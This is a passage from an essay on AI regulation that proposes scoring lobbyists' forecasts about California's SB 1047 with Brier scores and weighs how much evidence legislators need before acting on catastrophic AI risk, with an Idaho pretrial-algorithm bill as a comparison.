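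A prediction that companies will "flee the state" can never be proved wrong if it has no date. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist, but that risk discourages exaggeration only if somebody can eventually catch it. A committee could ask each side for the probability that at least one covered developer will move its headquarters out of California within two years of the law taking effect.

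The forecasts can be scored with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an opponent gives a 70 percent chance of a move and a supporter gives 10 percent. The opponent scores 0.49 and the supporter 0.01 if nobody moves, or 0.09 and 0.81 if somebody does. A single result may be luck, so the committee would need many such questions to judge which groups forecast well.

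If a company says it is 20 percent likely to leave under the law and 5 percent likely to leave without it, it is claiming the law raises its chance of leaving by 15 percentage points. Only one of those forecasts can be scored, because the bill is either signed or vetoed. Even if that forecast were accurate, it wouldn't prove that the law affected the company's chance of leaving.

Scoring forecasts also works badly for disasters. If one person thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and another thinks 0.1 percent, a year without one gives little evidence about who is right. It would be better to ask about earlier signs of danger, such as whether a randomised trial will show by a certain date that language models help beginners complete more steps of a virus-making task. Researchers could have used Hong and colleagues' trial to score that forecast.

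### How much evidence should legislators require?

Checking claims more carefully would not have settled whether to pass SB 1047, because people also disagreed about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts. Newsom wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", while Wiener thought waiting for certainty would mean never legislating.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticised demands for evidence like Newsom's. They argued that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used similar demands to delay regulation. They wanted governments to begin with rules that help people find and study AI's risks.

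The comparison with tobacco is a fair reason to question motives, but the evidence of harm from AI was weaker. By the mid-1960s, independent researchers had linked smoking to cancer in many studies. As of early 2024, the main experiments on AI and biological weapons had found no statistically significant effect, so someone who asked for more evidence about AI wasn't necessarily trying to hide what scientists already knew.

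Some of the evidence that critics wanted could not yet exist, because nobody had built a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover. Once such models existed, their developers would control much of the information about them. Requiring proof first would in practice have meant waiting for companies to build the models and then hoping they shared what they found.

The right standard of evidence also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A law that costs developers $20 million a year would have to reduce the annual chance of a $500 million disaster by 4 percentage points to justify its cost. For a $50 billion disaster, 0.04 points would be enough. This is a good reason to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is very large. But no experiment can measure a change of 0.04 points in the risk of a disaster, and this reasoning could justify almost any rule if the imagined disaster is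 large enough. Supporters still need to explain how the harm would happen and why their rule would make it less likely.

Disclosure rules such as SB 53's avoid part of this problem, but companies may publish only what suits them, and officials may lack the skill or time to use the reports. A reporting rule that turns out to be useless may also be hard to repeal.

Idaho's legislators had a smaller dispute of this kind in 2019, over a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. According to Jacobson and colleagues, supporters warned of racial bias, and a witness for the state's criminal defence lawyers called the danger "a theoretical potential problem". The sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the amended bill passed unanimously. It required public access to the documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets,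 so that outsiders could check for bias.
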